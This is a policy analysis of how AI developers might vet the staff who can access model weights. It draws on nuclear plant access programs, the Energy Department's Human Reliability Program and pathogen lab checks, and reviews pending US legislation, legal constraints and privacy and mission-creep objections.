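American and allied clearances protect government secrets, so neither kind solves a developer's problem of protecting unclassified weights. Vetting at nuclear power plants is a closer precedent. A reactor operator needs no security clearance, but her employer is not allowed to let her into the plant unescorted until it has investigated her background, given her a psychological test and sent her fingerprints to the FBI. Several smaller federal programs also vet private employees without requiring a classified contract.

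### How nuclear plants vet their staff

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, requires plants to run an "unescorted access authorization" program. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, the program must give high assurance that people are "trustworthy and reliable." It covers anyone who enters the protected parts of a plant without an escort, along with guards and the officials who decide on access. It also covers anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even from home. A cluster administrator at an AI developer has similar power.

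The process, as of July 2026, runs roughly as follows.

1. The applicant consents in writing and discloses her personal history. If she withdraws her consent, other plants can see that she did.
2. The company verifies her identity and, if she is a foreign national, her immigration status.
3. The company asks employers about the past three years, reviews her credit history, and speaks to references who are not close relatives or housemates.
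4. The company sends her fingerprints through the NRC to the FBI, which returns any criminal record.
5. She takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist also interviews her if her scores raise concerns or her job is critical to the plant's safety or security.
6. She takes a drug and alcohol test, and passes an exam on recognizing worrying behavior in colleagues.
7. A reviewing official at the company weighs the results and grants or refuses access.

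At nuclear plants, the government sets the vetting standard and supplies records that the company could not otherwise get, but the company investigates and decides. Congress required the FBI fingerprint check in 1986. Plants also send the names of people with access to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which maintains the terrorist watchlist. According to FindLaw's copy of the fingerprint rule, some people whom the government has already vetted are exempt, including holders of active clearances. A company may not deny someone access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal.

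Plants hire hundreds of temporary contractors whenever they refuel a reactor, so they usually need to finish these checks in days or weeks. This is possible partly because the investigation is shallower than one for a Top Secret clearance. It covers three years of employment, while the SF-86 covers ten, and no federal investigator has to interview the applicant's friends. If a former employer doesn't answer within three business days, the plant can use another source.

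Citizenship is not required. If a foreign national has less than seven years of American credit history, the company must document its attempts to get financial information from abroad. A February 2026 NRC notice covers visitors who may lawfully do business in the United States but whose records in a federal immigration database may show that they cannot take a job there. In such cases, plants can rely on other evidence of the visitor's status.

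#### Shared records

Plants share access records through an industry database. A contractor who moves to a new plant within 30 days only has to give consent, update her history and prove her identity. After more than a year away, she needs another psychological assessment, and after three years she repeats the whole process.

Plants also share information that can count against a worker. A plant that learns something seriously adverse about her must, on the same day, tell every other plant where she has access. If one plant denies her access, another may not admit her, even with an escort, unless it completes the full initial vetting process.

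#### Monitoring after approval

Everyone in the program must report their own arrests and worrying behavior by colleagues. If a report gives the reviewing official reason to doubt someone's reliability, the official must withdraw or end that person's access while investigating. Supervisors review each person every year, and the company repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For network administrators, guards, reactor operators and some others, the company repeats those checks every three years and the psychological assessment every five.

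At least every 31 days, managers also have to reapprove the list of people who may enter each vital area and remove anyone who no longer needs to go there. An AI developer could do the same for access to its model weights without government help.

Drug and alcohol testing falls under separate "fitness for duty" rules, which also limit working hours. In the late 2010s the industry reported roughly 150,000 tests and about a thousand violations a year. At a random testing rate of 50 percent, a plant with 1,000 staff must carry out 500 random tests a year. People return to the pool right after each test, so some take two and many take none. If each selection is independent, the share who take none in a year is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent.

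#### Challenging a refusal

Under the NRC's rule, a company that refuses an applicant access must tell her why, let her add information, and offer an impartial internal review. She cannot have access during the review. The rule gives her no right to a hearing before a judge, which a defense contractor's employee can request. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that a union contract could let workers take a refusal to an arbitrator, but most AI engineers have no union.

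### The nuclear industry's record

No insider is known to have caused a radioactive release at an American power plant, but vetting is only one possible reason. Plants also have armed guards, locked areas and backup safety systems. Outsiders also can't fully assess the access programs. After September 11, 2001, the NRC tightened access through orders, and plants revised their security plans to comply. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) explains that the details are Safeguards Information, a legal category for sensitive but unclassified information about nuclear security.

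Sharif Mobley's case shows how the program can fail. He passed the checks and worked as a laborer at several plants in the eastern United States between 2002 and 2008. In 2010 Yemeni authorities detained him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. A review by the NRC's inspector general found that he had made extremist remarks to coworkers, who were supposed to report such behavior but had not. Nobody has produced evidence that he planned to sabotage a plant.

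Leaving the decision to the company has a different weakness. In 2007 a former security manager warned the NRC that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC passed the complaint to the plant's owner, which found no evidence to support it, but a guard then filmed his colleagues asleep.

The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, reports that attempts to cheat on drug tests account for 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year. This counts only people who were caught, most of whom handed over a sample that wasn't theirs, such as synthetic urine. The NRC proposes to let plants test saliva in all cases, because staff can watch the person provide it.

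The proposal would also relax the program in several ways:

- The random testing rate for most plant employees would fall from 50 to 25 percent. At that rate about 78 percent would take no random test in a given year.
- Companies would stop repeating credit checks after the first one.
- Supervisors who see an employee often enough to judge her reliability would no longer have to complete a yearly review.
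- Plants that joined a government alert service, such as the FBI's Rap Back, could repeat criminal checks less often.
- Companies would audit their own programs every three years instead of every two.

The NRC says that repeating credit checks has added little value and that criminal history updates and colleagues' reports reveal problems better. Repeat credit checks may be even less useful to AI developers, whose engineers are highly paid. But the NRC doesn't say how many problems each method found, and it wrote the proposal in response to a presidential order to reduce burdens on the industry. Its case for fewer random tests is stronger because it rests on about 35 years of results, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as plant employees.

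The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. That total includes changes to guards, barriers and drills, so it doesn't show what vetting costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the rule would let owners "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorists, simply to save them money. In July the NRC extended the public comment period.

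Government inspections are also changing. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) lists the inspection procedures for access authorization and fitness for duty among those the NRC is retiring. A program in which companies make the decisions depends heavily on outside oversight, so anyone who copies it for AI should decide early who will provide that oversight.

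### The Human Reliability Program

The Energy Department runs a much stricter program, the Human Reliability Program. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it covers people who work with, guard or transport nuclear weapons or large quantities of weapons-usable material, and people who know weaknesses in how shipments are protected. Officials can add other jobs whose holders could significantly harm national security, but they must first consider whether tighter controls would make this unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. The example developer likewise restricted access to its weights before vetting anyone.

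Everyone in the program needs a Q authorization, which normally excludes noncitizens. The department then adds further requirements:

- Each year the person goes through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment that includes an interview with a psychologist, a management evaluation and a review of her security file.
- She takes at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every 12 months, and has two hours to appear after notification.
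- She must not have used a hallucinogen in the past five years. SEAD 4 sets no such fixed period.
- She must tell the site's medical staff immediately about any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment.
- For some jobs she also undergoes a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

A Q authorization doesn't guarantee certification, because officials can reject someone for the program over a concern that the clearance process has already resolved in their favor.

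A supervisor who reasonably believes that an employee is unreliable must immediately remove the employee from sensitive duties, bar even escorted access to the material, and notify a program official within 24 hours. The removal is only a precaution and is not in itself grounds for cutting the employee's pay. Supervisors may be more willing to act on a doubt when doing so doesn't automatically end a colleague's career.

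If the department later revokes her certification, she has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing before an administrative judge. At a hearing, she must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertifying her. The judge will not consider evidence that she has reformed since the decision. Either side can then ask an under secretary for a final ruling.

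If the example developer applied this program to its 100 most sensitive staff, it would need at least 100 medical assessments, 100 drug tests and 100 alcohol tests every year. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford these, but it would find it harder to persuade researchers to report every prescription to a company doctor, particularly if a competitor didn't ask them to.

Strict screening does not guarantee that an organization handles insider risk well overall. GAO reported in 2023 that the Energy Department still had not fully implemented its separate insider-threat program, more than eight years after setting it up.

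### Nuclear secrets and materials in private hands

The Energy Department also issues access permits to companies that need Restricted Data for their own business. A company developing a new way to enrich uranium can apply for a permit even if it has no government contract and no agency wants to buy anything from it. The company pays for clearing its staff, who need L or Q authorizations, and must protect the data under federal rules.

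These permits show that the government can clear private staff for a commercial purpose. They would be of little use to an AI developer, however, because they cover data on civilian uses of nuclear energy, and testing whether a model could reveal a weapon design would require other data.

Fuel plants that handle weapons-grade material are a better precedent for weights. Under an NRC rule that FindLaw reproduces, such a plant must identify every job whose holder could steal the material or commit dangerous sabotage, whether alone, with a person who lacks the highest authorization, or by directing or forcing someone else to help. People in those jobs need NRC authorization because of what they can reach, whether or not it is classified. A developer could apply the same test to its weights. Unlike a list of job titles, the test would cover a manager who can coerce a subordinate.

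The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) set the rules for access permits and the Human Reliability Program to expire in five years, though the department can extend that date. The change was due to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless the department withdrew it in response to significant objections.

### Laboratory workers and infrastructure owners

Scientists who handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, which US law calls "select agents," go through a narrower check. Congress required it in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The laboratory names the people who need access, and each of them sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI. The FBI searches government databases but doesn't interview anyone. The Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture then tells the laboratory whether each person may have access.

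The grounds for refusal are mostly fixed categories, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or a dishonorable discharge. The departments can also refuse someone whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism or of being an agent of a foreign power. Noncitizens are eligible, except visa holders from countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, which do not include China.

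An approval lasts at most three years. The FBI handles a few thousand of these checks a year, typically within weeks, and finds only a handful of people barred by law. This may be because the check deters unsuitable people from applying, or because it misses most of them. For the most dangerous agents, laboratories must also judge whether staff are suitable and keep monitoring them.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, had sent the anthrax letters, which killed five people. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts judged that his mental-health history should have kept him away from anthrax. He had kept working with it until late 2007, years after the FBI checks began.

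The Department of Homeland Security runs a clearance program for owners of critical infrastructure that lets people in private firms receive classified warnings even if their firm has no classified contract. A federal official nominates someone whose job requires threat information, and the department approves the nomination. The nominee must be a US citizen and goes through an ordinary investigation, usually for a Secret clearance. She normally reads the material at a government site, so her company doesn't need a secure room.

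Information technology is one of the government's critical-infrastructure sectors, so officials could plausibly nominate the example developer's security chief and a few executives for clearances, but not the 60 people who can move weights or disable safeguards.

### The programs compared

| Program | Legal basis | Who decides | Noncitizens | Monitoring | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant access | Atomic Energy Act and NRC rules | The company | Eligible | Colleagues' reports, random tests, new record checks every 3 or 5 years | Internal company review |
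| Human Reliability Program | Atomic Energy Act, other statutes and executive orders | Energy Department | Normally excluded | Yearly medical and supervisory reviews, random tests | Hearing, then an under secretary |
| Access permits | Atomic Energy Act | Energy Department | Normally excluded | Same as for other L and Q holders | Hearing on a person's clearance |
| Select-agent check | Bioterrorism law of 2002 | Health or Agriculture Department, after an FBI search | Eligible, with exceptions | New check at least every 3 years | Written request to the department |
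| Critical-infrastructure clearance | Executive Order 13549 | Department of Homeland Security | Excluded | Same as for other clearance holders | Written reply and appeal |

Only the nuclear plant program leaves the final decision to the employer. Only that program and the select-agent check could cover most of the 24 noncitizens among the 60 people in the example developer's most sensitive jobs.

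### From a reactor to a computing cluster

The nuclear division of labor would suit AI developers in one respect, because they know their own systems best and the government has records they lack. But a saboteur at a nuclear plant has to reach the right equipment inside a fenced site and damage it, which gives guards time to respond, and an escort can stop a visitor who tries to tamper with a valve. At an AI company, an administrator with broad permissions can start copying weights from home in seconds, and withdrawing that person's access doesn't recover a copy that has already left the company. A developer would therefore have to rely more than a power plant does on two-person approval and limits on outgoing data.

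Behavioral observation would also be less effective. Operators spend whole shifts together in a control room and can see if a colleague is drunk or distressed, whereas engineers who work remotely may know each other mainly through messages. Computer logs would partly compensate, but they can't show changes in someone's debts or politics.

The hazard at a reactor is also easier to define. Engineers can calculate how much radiation an attack might release, and the NRC's proposal would use that calculation to decide how much vetting a plant needs. A plant could use a lighter program, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, if it could show that no attack would cause more than a set dose, without relying on guards or operators to prevent it. That program omits the psychological assessment. Nobody has an equally accepted way to calculate the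 harm a stolen model could do, and that harm may change with each release. A regulator would have to revise the list of covered models and jobs far more often than the NRC revises its list of critical positions.

Frequent job changes are probably a smaller obstacle than the length of each check, because nuclear contractors also move constantly and the shared records were built for them. Suppose a quarter of the example developer's 100 most sensitive staff leave every year, and the company can start vetting replacements only after it hires them. If each case took 243 days, the average for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, about 17 of the 100 posts would lack a vetted employee at any time. If a nuclear-style check took three weeks, one or two would.

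The dangerous material at a reactor stays there when a contractor leaves, but an AI researcher who leaves a company still knows its training methods.

Sharing refusals between companies could harm workers much more in the AI industry than in the nuclear industry. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so one company's mistaken refusal could shut a researcher out of most jobs in her field. A company might also be tempted to label a whistleblower or a top researcher who is leaving as unreliable. If AI developers shared records as nuclear plants do, rejected staff would need a way to appeal to someone outside the company, as workers in the Human Reliability Program can.

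A developer that adopted the medical and drug tests on its own would also face legal limits. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations of employees, including many psychological tests. California generally bars employers from penalizing staff for using marijuana off duty, with exceptions for jobs that require federal clearance or testing. Nuclear plants can cite a federal rule that requires their tests.

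Safeguards Information is the nearest nuclear equivalent to a developer's secrets, because much of it is unclassified information that companies hold about their own plants. People generally must undergo a fingerprint check and have a need to know before they can see it. Companies have had to store it on computers with no network connection, but the NRC now proposes to let staff view it over a network, partly because the existing rule burdens companies designing new reactors. Isolating model weights would be harder, because a developer has to run them across thousands of connected chips.

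Another limit of the nuclear check is that the NRC's rule requires a search of criminal records but not of counterintelligence files, which are the records developers most lack. Under the select-agent check, officials can refuse a suspected foreign agent and tell the laboratory their decision without sharing the file. Running a similar search on the example developer's 100 most sensitive staff would add little to the few thousand the FBI already handles each year, and about 40 of the 100 would be noncitizens, who can't be considered for clearances. The search would find only people who had already come to the government's attention. The FBI would also need new legal authority, because the 2002 law covers only people who handle pathogens and toxins.

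## Government vetting without a classified contract

A developer with no classified contract could have its most sensitive staff vetted in at least five ways. The table lists them in order of government involvement.

| Design | Who decides on access | Who sees the file | Existing authority | New law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private vetting to a published standard | The company | The company, any firm it hires and often the applicant | Ordinary employment law | None, unless the company wants to keep an outside firm's report from the applicant |
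| Government record check with a yes-or-no reply | The company, or the government if its reply is binding | The government | None specific to AI staff | A statute opening FBI and counterintelligence files |
| Full investigation without a clearance | The company, on the government's recommendation | The government, with parts open to the applicant | None for people who do no government work | A statute covering private staff, funding and appeals |
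| Sponsored clearances for selected staff | The government | The government, with parts open to the applicant | Executive Orders 12968 and 13549 | None for people who need classified warnings, but a new order or statute for people who only guard weights |
| A legal duty to vet | Whoever the statute names | Whoever the statute names | None at the federal level | A statute defining the companies, jobs, checks and appeals |

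### Private vetting and California law

A developer can begin private vetting immediately, using the SL5 Task Force's five sensitivity levels or its own rules. It can ask staff about debts and foreign business partners, call references, and refuse access to anyone who won't answer. But it can do little to check what people tell it about foreign contacts. If it hires an outside firm for this vetting, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act restricts the firm's work.

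Besides the disclosure rules that Tom Lyons criticized before the Senate Judiciary Committee, the act has several other effects:

- The firm generally cannot report a conviction more than seven years old.
- The firm cannot pass on a friend's or neighbor's damaging claim unless it has tried to confirm it with someone else who has direct knowledge, or the friend or neighbor is the best possible source.
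- A company that breaks the rules can owe the applicant $10,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal costs.

Lyons's complaint applies to routine screening by outside firms, but an employer that already suspects someone of wrongdoing doesn't have to give her advance notice or a copy of the report. A developer that saw an engineer copying files at night could therefore have her investigated without alerting her.

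Most of the act also doesn't apply when a company uses its own investigators, though the company must usually give people copies of any public records it collects about them. A large developer with its own counterintelligence team could look into an applicant's foreign contacts without first describing the inquiry to her, while a start-up that relied on an outside firm would have to tell her in advance. California's general privacy law might still let her ask the large developer what it had on file.

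Just Security suggests that Congress override the state's procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the state's other protections in place. To keep a report secret, Congress would also have to amend the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires private employers to give an applicant a copy of an outside firm's report before they reject her because of it. The act's national security exception covers only federal agencies.

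### Government record checks

A record check could work much like the FBI's check on scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. The company would send names, fingerprints and signed consent forms to the government. Officials would search criminal and counterintelligence records and answer yes or no, without giving the company reasons.

The FBI needs a statute before it can run routine fingerprint checks for private employers. Congress has passed such statutes for several industries but not for AI. The Privacy Act lets an agency disclose a person's record with her written consent, but her consent wouldn't oblige any agency to run the search or pay for it.

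If the government kept the file, the California act would probably not apply. The act covers firms that report on people for a fee, and it excludes agencies that keep records mainly for law enforcement. A state also generally can't regulate how a federal agency does its work.

A foreign intelligence service could have two recruits apply for sensitive jobs and learn, even from one-word replies, which of them the government already knew about. Officials could make this harder by refusing people on several grounds, including criminal records, so that a refusal wouldn't necessarily indicate suspected espionage.

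An agency might also answer yes about someone it suspects. Counterintelligence officers sometimes prefer to watch a suspected spy, and a refusal would alert that person. The company could then be wrongly reassured by the answer, so it would be unwise to relax its controls for anyone who passed.

### Full investigations without a clearance

DCSA could give an engineer who works with model weights the same investigation it gives applicants for a Top Secret clearance, then send her employer a recommendation. Lying on the government's form would be a crime even though she was not applying for a clearance.

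Federal vetting rules cover people who work for the executive branch or on its behalf. The president could widen them, but the statute that gives federal investigators access to police records covers only listed purposes, which do not include protecting a private company's secrets. Someone would also have to pay for the vetting, since agencies normally pay DCSA for each investigation it does for them.

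Nevo's proposal for a government-owned AI data center would avoid part of this problem. As the owner, the government could set conditions of entry, and Nevo proposes limiting physical access to vetted people needed to run the site. But he estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and their entry rules would not cover copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

#### Secret files and lost jobs

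The government has vetted private workers on secret evidence before. During the Korean War, the Coast Guard screened merchant seamen and dockworkers to prevent sabotage, although most of them never handled classified information. Those it rejected could lose their livelihoods without learning who had accused them or exactly what they had supposedly done. In *Parker v. Lester* (1955), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that this procedure violated the seamen's right to due process.

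A vetting program for AI companies could have the same flaw even if the government only made recommendations. The company would formally make the decision, but few security chiefs would give someone access to model weights after the government had advised against it. A court might therefore treat the recommendation as the real decision. To reduce that risk, the government could give the engineer a summary of its reasons and let an independent reviewer with access to the whole file decide her appeal.

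The company would also take a legal risk. If a rejected engineer sued for discrimination, the company couldn't explain the government's recommendation because it had never seen the basis for it. The Civil Rights Act's national security exception covers requirements under a security program, and voluntary advice may not count as a requirement.

### Clearances for selected staff

The government can already sponsor clearances for the example developer's security chief and a few executives so that they can receive threat warnings. In theory, officials could stretch this practice to vet the 60 people who can move model weights or disable safeguards, by offering each of them a classified briefing as the grounds for a clearance investigation.

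Executive Order 12968 is meant to prevent that. It requires a demonstrated, foreseeable need for classified information and forbids agencies from requesting more clearances than they need. It also forbids granting eligibility only so that someone can enter a controlled area. A president could change the order, but the 24 noncitizens among the 60 would remain excluded as long as clearances required citizenship.

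In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the government's personnel office to start setting up a national security reserve of AI experts from outside government. This could become another reason to clear AI company staff, since an engineer who joined could be sponsored for a clearance if her reserve work involved classified information. Her employer might benefit from the investigation, but the government would choose her for her skills, not her access to model weights.

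### A legal duty to vet

No federal law requires AI developers to vet their staff. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from both insiders and outsiders, but lets them choose the methods.

A federal vetting requirement could follow the nuclear model, in which the government sets the standard and companies decide whether each person meets it. Congress would have to define which AI models and jobs the requirement covered, and give companies access to government records. It would also have to decide who hears appeals and whether a company that followed the rules could still be sued.

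Government contracts are a weaker form of compulsion. The Pentagon could refuse to buy AI from companies that don't vet the people who control the weights, but a company could avoid this condition by giving up the Pentagon's business.

### The June 2026 memorandum

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 is the clearest official offer of help so far. The White House gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with threat intelligence, joint tests of companies' defenses and better protection for data centers.

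Because vetting is optional, the agencies could carry out the instruction without vetting anyone. The memorandum gives them no new legal powers or money and creates no rights that a rejected engineer could enforce. It is addressed to the FBI's director, among other officials, but its partnership clause omits the FBI, which holds many of the records that a company would most want searched.

None of the agencies appears to have announced a vetting service by the end of November 2026, though they may be working privately with some developers. On October 7, four days after the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Pentagon about insider threats at AI companies. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he asked for a briefing covering which Pentagon offices were responsible for countering them. His request suggests that even an interested member of Congress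 couldn't readily tell who was in charge.

### What Congress has passed

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, as Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) reported. The law firm Akin's summary of the bills, *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*, notes that an earlier version, section 1627, required the framework to address workforce risks. Congress enacted the provision as section 1513, which includes insider threats among those risks and lets the Pentagon apply the framework to contractors.

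This gives the Pentagon a way to demand vetting through its contracts. It doesn't let a developer search government files or have its engineers investigated, so a contractor told to reduce insider risk would still depend mainly on private checks.

According to Legis1, a site that covers legislation, section 6601 of the same act directs the head of the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The guidance could help a company choose its own checks, but it would not provide the missing records either.

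### The bills before Congress

Banks, a Republican, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601, on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would cover a company that has or seeks Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did.

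Covered companies would have three main duties:

- With every bid, they would report their policies on personnel vetting, insider threats, access controls, supply chains and the protection of model weights, along with known or suspected security incidents.
- They would recertify this information at least every 90 days.
- They would notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that posed an acute national security risk. The defense secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

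The Pentagon would have 180 days after enactment to write the detailed rules. It would also issue voluntary guidance on reducing insider risk.

S. 5601 would require companies to describe their vetting, but not to improve it. If the example developer met both tests and told the Pentagon that it ran only a criminal records check on its 60 weights custodians, it would have complied. The report could still change the developer's behavior, since a buyer who reads of weak vetting may buy from another company. The reports would also give officials their first systematic comparison of how developers vet staff.

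The bill would also miss some developers. If a contractor sells the Pentagon a planning tool that runs on another company's model, the contractor would have to report, but its staff may have no access to the original weights. The model's developer, whose staff do have access, would be covered only if it met the contract test itself.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), offered in the House, proposed a lighter approach for the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The Pentagon would publish voluntary guidance on vetting, monitoring and access controls, and identify the roles that need the most protection. It would then study the risks and update the guidance within a year. The amendment sets no minimum contract value, so it would cover small contractors, but it expressly allows contractors to ignore the guidance.

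Other proposals have less to do with vetting. The House's draft bill included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Senators Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment on collaboration against foreign threats to AI. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table," which means it was not adopted but could be considered later.

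Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 bill by December 1. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to use the bill to tighten controls on chip exports, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Insider vetting would have to compete with that push for attention. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain because the parties disagree about total defense spending and possible military action against Iran.

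S. 5601 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless lawmakers pass it or add it to another bill. If it lapses, its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. That may help because Gillibrand would be in the majority.

### Where the proposals differ

Two of the three most detailed proposals share an author. Sella Nevo wrote the Institute for Progress essay and is a senior author of the agenda by researchers at RAND, the security company Irregular and other organizations. The third, Just Security's article, comes from a different field, export control.

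Gekker and colleagues would involve the government most. Their agenda includes formal clearances, sponsorship by federal agencies, and a statute that sets criteria for which AI companies must comply. They also want legal protection for trade secrets that companies share with the government during vetting. As an alternative to clearances, they suggest tailored investigations. These fit the problem of unclassified weights better, but Gekker and colleagues don't choose between the two approaches.

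Nevo proposes that the government develop screening methods before deciding whether to require them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would lead, with help from DCSA. He argues that companies underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and a company that spends heavily on protection can fall behind one that doesn't. If he is right, voluntary screening will probably be too weak, at least at companies that feel this pressure most. The White House, by contrast, left CISA out of the partnership clause.

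The Just Security proposal would leave developers in charge and reserve the deepest checks for people who can move weights or disable safeguards. The government would publish a clear framework so that companies don't have to infer their duties from orders like the June 2026 license requirement. This approach would be easier to start than a clearance program and could include noncitizens. But it is mainly meant for foreign staff, so the example developer would have to extend it to the 36 citizens among its 60 custodians.

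The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of the ten most important priorities. That list included information sharing, confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware for model weights. Just over 20 people took part, but their rankings support spending on technical controls before a large vetting program.

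### Objections

#### Privacy

A thorough questionnaire reveals an applicant's debts, medical treatment and foreign relatives, who never agreed to take part. If the example developer collected questionnaires from all 4,000 staff, as the SL5 standard requires, the answers would be a tempting target for foreign intelligence services. An employer might also use an employee's answers against them in a pay dispute.

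If the government kept the files, employers couldn't misuse them, but intruders might still steal them, as happened at a federal agency in 2015. Vetting only the 100 staff in the most sensitive roles would reduce the damage in either case. Congress could also require whoever holds the files to delete them a fixed time after a person's access ends.

#### Mission creep

Officials could gradually apply the checks to more people. A program for the 100 staff in the example developer's most sensitive roles would grow to cover 1,600 if a regulator added everyone who can use core research systems or query unreleased models. Each addition could seem reasonable, because researchers' knowledge is valuable and unreleased models can be dangerous.

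The questions asked in vetting can also expand beyond their original purpose. The Coast Guard began its program to prevent sabotage, but came to ask seamen about their political beliefs and associations. More than 17 years after the program began, the Supreme Court held in *Schneider v. Smith* (1968) that Congress had not authorized such questions. A new statute could list the jobs it covers and the permitted grounds for refusal, and could expire unless Congress renewed it. These limits would make expansion slower and more visible, though a later Congress could remove them.

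#### The burden on small companies

Suppose a 30-person start-up trains a powerful model and ten of its staff can copy the weights. It would have to vet a third of its workforce, compared with 2.5 percent at the example developer. If two of those ten staff had to stop work while waiting for approval, the start-up might miss a release.

Exempting companies by size would protect start-ups but could leave a dangerous model poorly guarded. It would be better to base vetting requirements on what the model can do, with the government paying for checks at small companies. Developers who intend to publish their weights could be exempt from checks related to custody of those weights, since the weights would stop being secret at release. Staff who could sabotage such a model before release might still need vetting. S. 5601 avoids most of the burden on small companies because its $100 million threshold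 excludes nearly all small contractors.

#### State control of research

A government that vets researchers gains influence over who may do research. Because there are so few frontier developers, one refusal could end a career. During a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon criticized the company's reliance on staff with ties to China. If the Pentagon had been advising on access for those staff, outsiders could not have told whether a refusal reflected a real threat or was meant to pressure the company.

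The company would keep the final decision, as supporters can point out, but this is weak protection if executives fear blame for ignoring a warning. Fixed legal grounds for refusal and an appeal to someone outside the vetting agency would help more. The government could also publish the number of refusals at each company, which might reveal a sudden rise after a political dispute. Very small numbers would have to stay confidential to avoid identifying individuals.

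#### Duties without warnings

S. 5601 would require companies to tell the Pentagon about acute risks within 72 hours, but the duties reported for the Pentagon don't include warning companies. Intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people of threats to their lives, but no comparable general duty to tell a company that a foreign service is recruiting its engineers. A developer could therefore file every report on time and still not know that the FBI was worried about one of its employees.

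Banks partly answers this objection in his October letter, which calls for a continuing conversation between the Pentagon and industry. The memorandum also offers threat intelligence to willing companies, but neither document creates an obligation. If Congress made vetting compulsory, it could require agencies to recheck approved staff when new intelligence arrived and to tell the company when someone's access should be restricted. An agency might still need to delay a warning to protect a source or an investigation. The statute could let a senior official approve each delay for a limited time, so that withholding a warning would require a decision.

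## Duties after clearance and the government's power to revoke it

A cleared employee has many duties to the government, though intelligence agencies have no general duty to warn a developer about its own staff. Most of the employee's duties end when her access does, but the duty of secrecy lasts for life. The government can withdraw the clearance, and courts rarely examine its reasons.

### What a cleared employee must report

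The main reporting rules are in Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), which took effect in 2017. The Department of Defense (2020) later applied it to all contractors' cleared employees. The duties grow with the level of clearance, and several would affect ordinary life at an AI company.

| What she must report | Who must report it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private foreign travel | Everyone with a clearance | A holiday in Portugal |
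| Close or continuing ties with foreign nationals | Everyone with a clearance | A friendship with a Canadian co-author |
| Worrying behavior by other cleared people | Everyone with a clearance | A colleague's unexplained wealth |
| A journalist's attempt to get classified or legally protected information | Everyone with a clearance | A call about a classified test |
| An unusual gain of $10,000 or more | Top Secret holders | A large one-off sale of company shares |
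| A foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days | Top Secret holders | A housemate on a student visa |
| Involvement in a foreign business | Top Secret holders | A stake in a Toronto start-up |

SEAD 3 generally requires a cleared employee to submit an itinerary and get approval before a private trip abroad, though agencies can relax this requirement. An agency can refuse a trip that poses an unacceptable risk, and she can lose her clearance if she goes anyway. Agencies set separate rules for official travel, but a trip to present her employer's commercial research probably counts as private. An invitation to speak in Shanghai at a week's notice could therefore be hard to accept. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* acknowledges the burden of collecting these reports from more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities.

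Reporting foreign contacts would be harder still, because SEAD 3 counts permanent residents as foreign nationals. It exempts limited or casual public contact but covers any private contact that involves exchanging personal information. Read literally, the rule could cover a lunch conversation about children. If the government cleared the 240 citizens in the example developer's top two groups, and each was friends with five of the 160 noncitizens who work beside them, they would have to file 1,200 initial reports about colleagues, plus updates whenever a friendship changed significantly.

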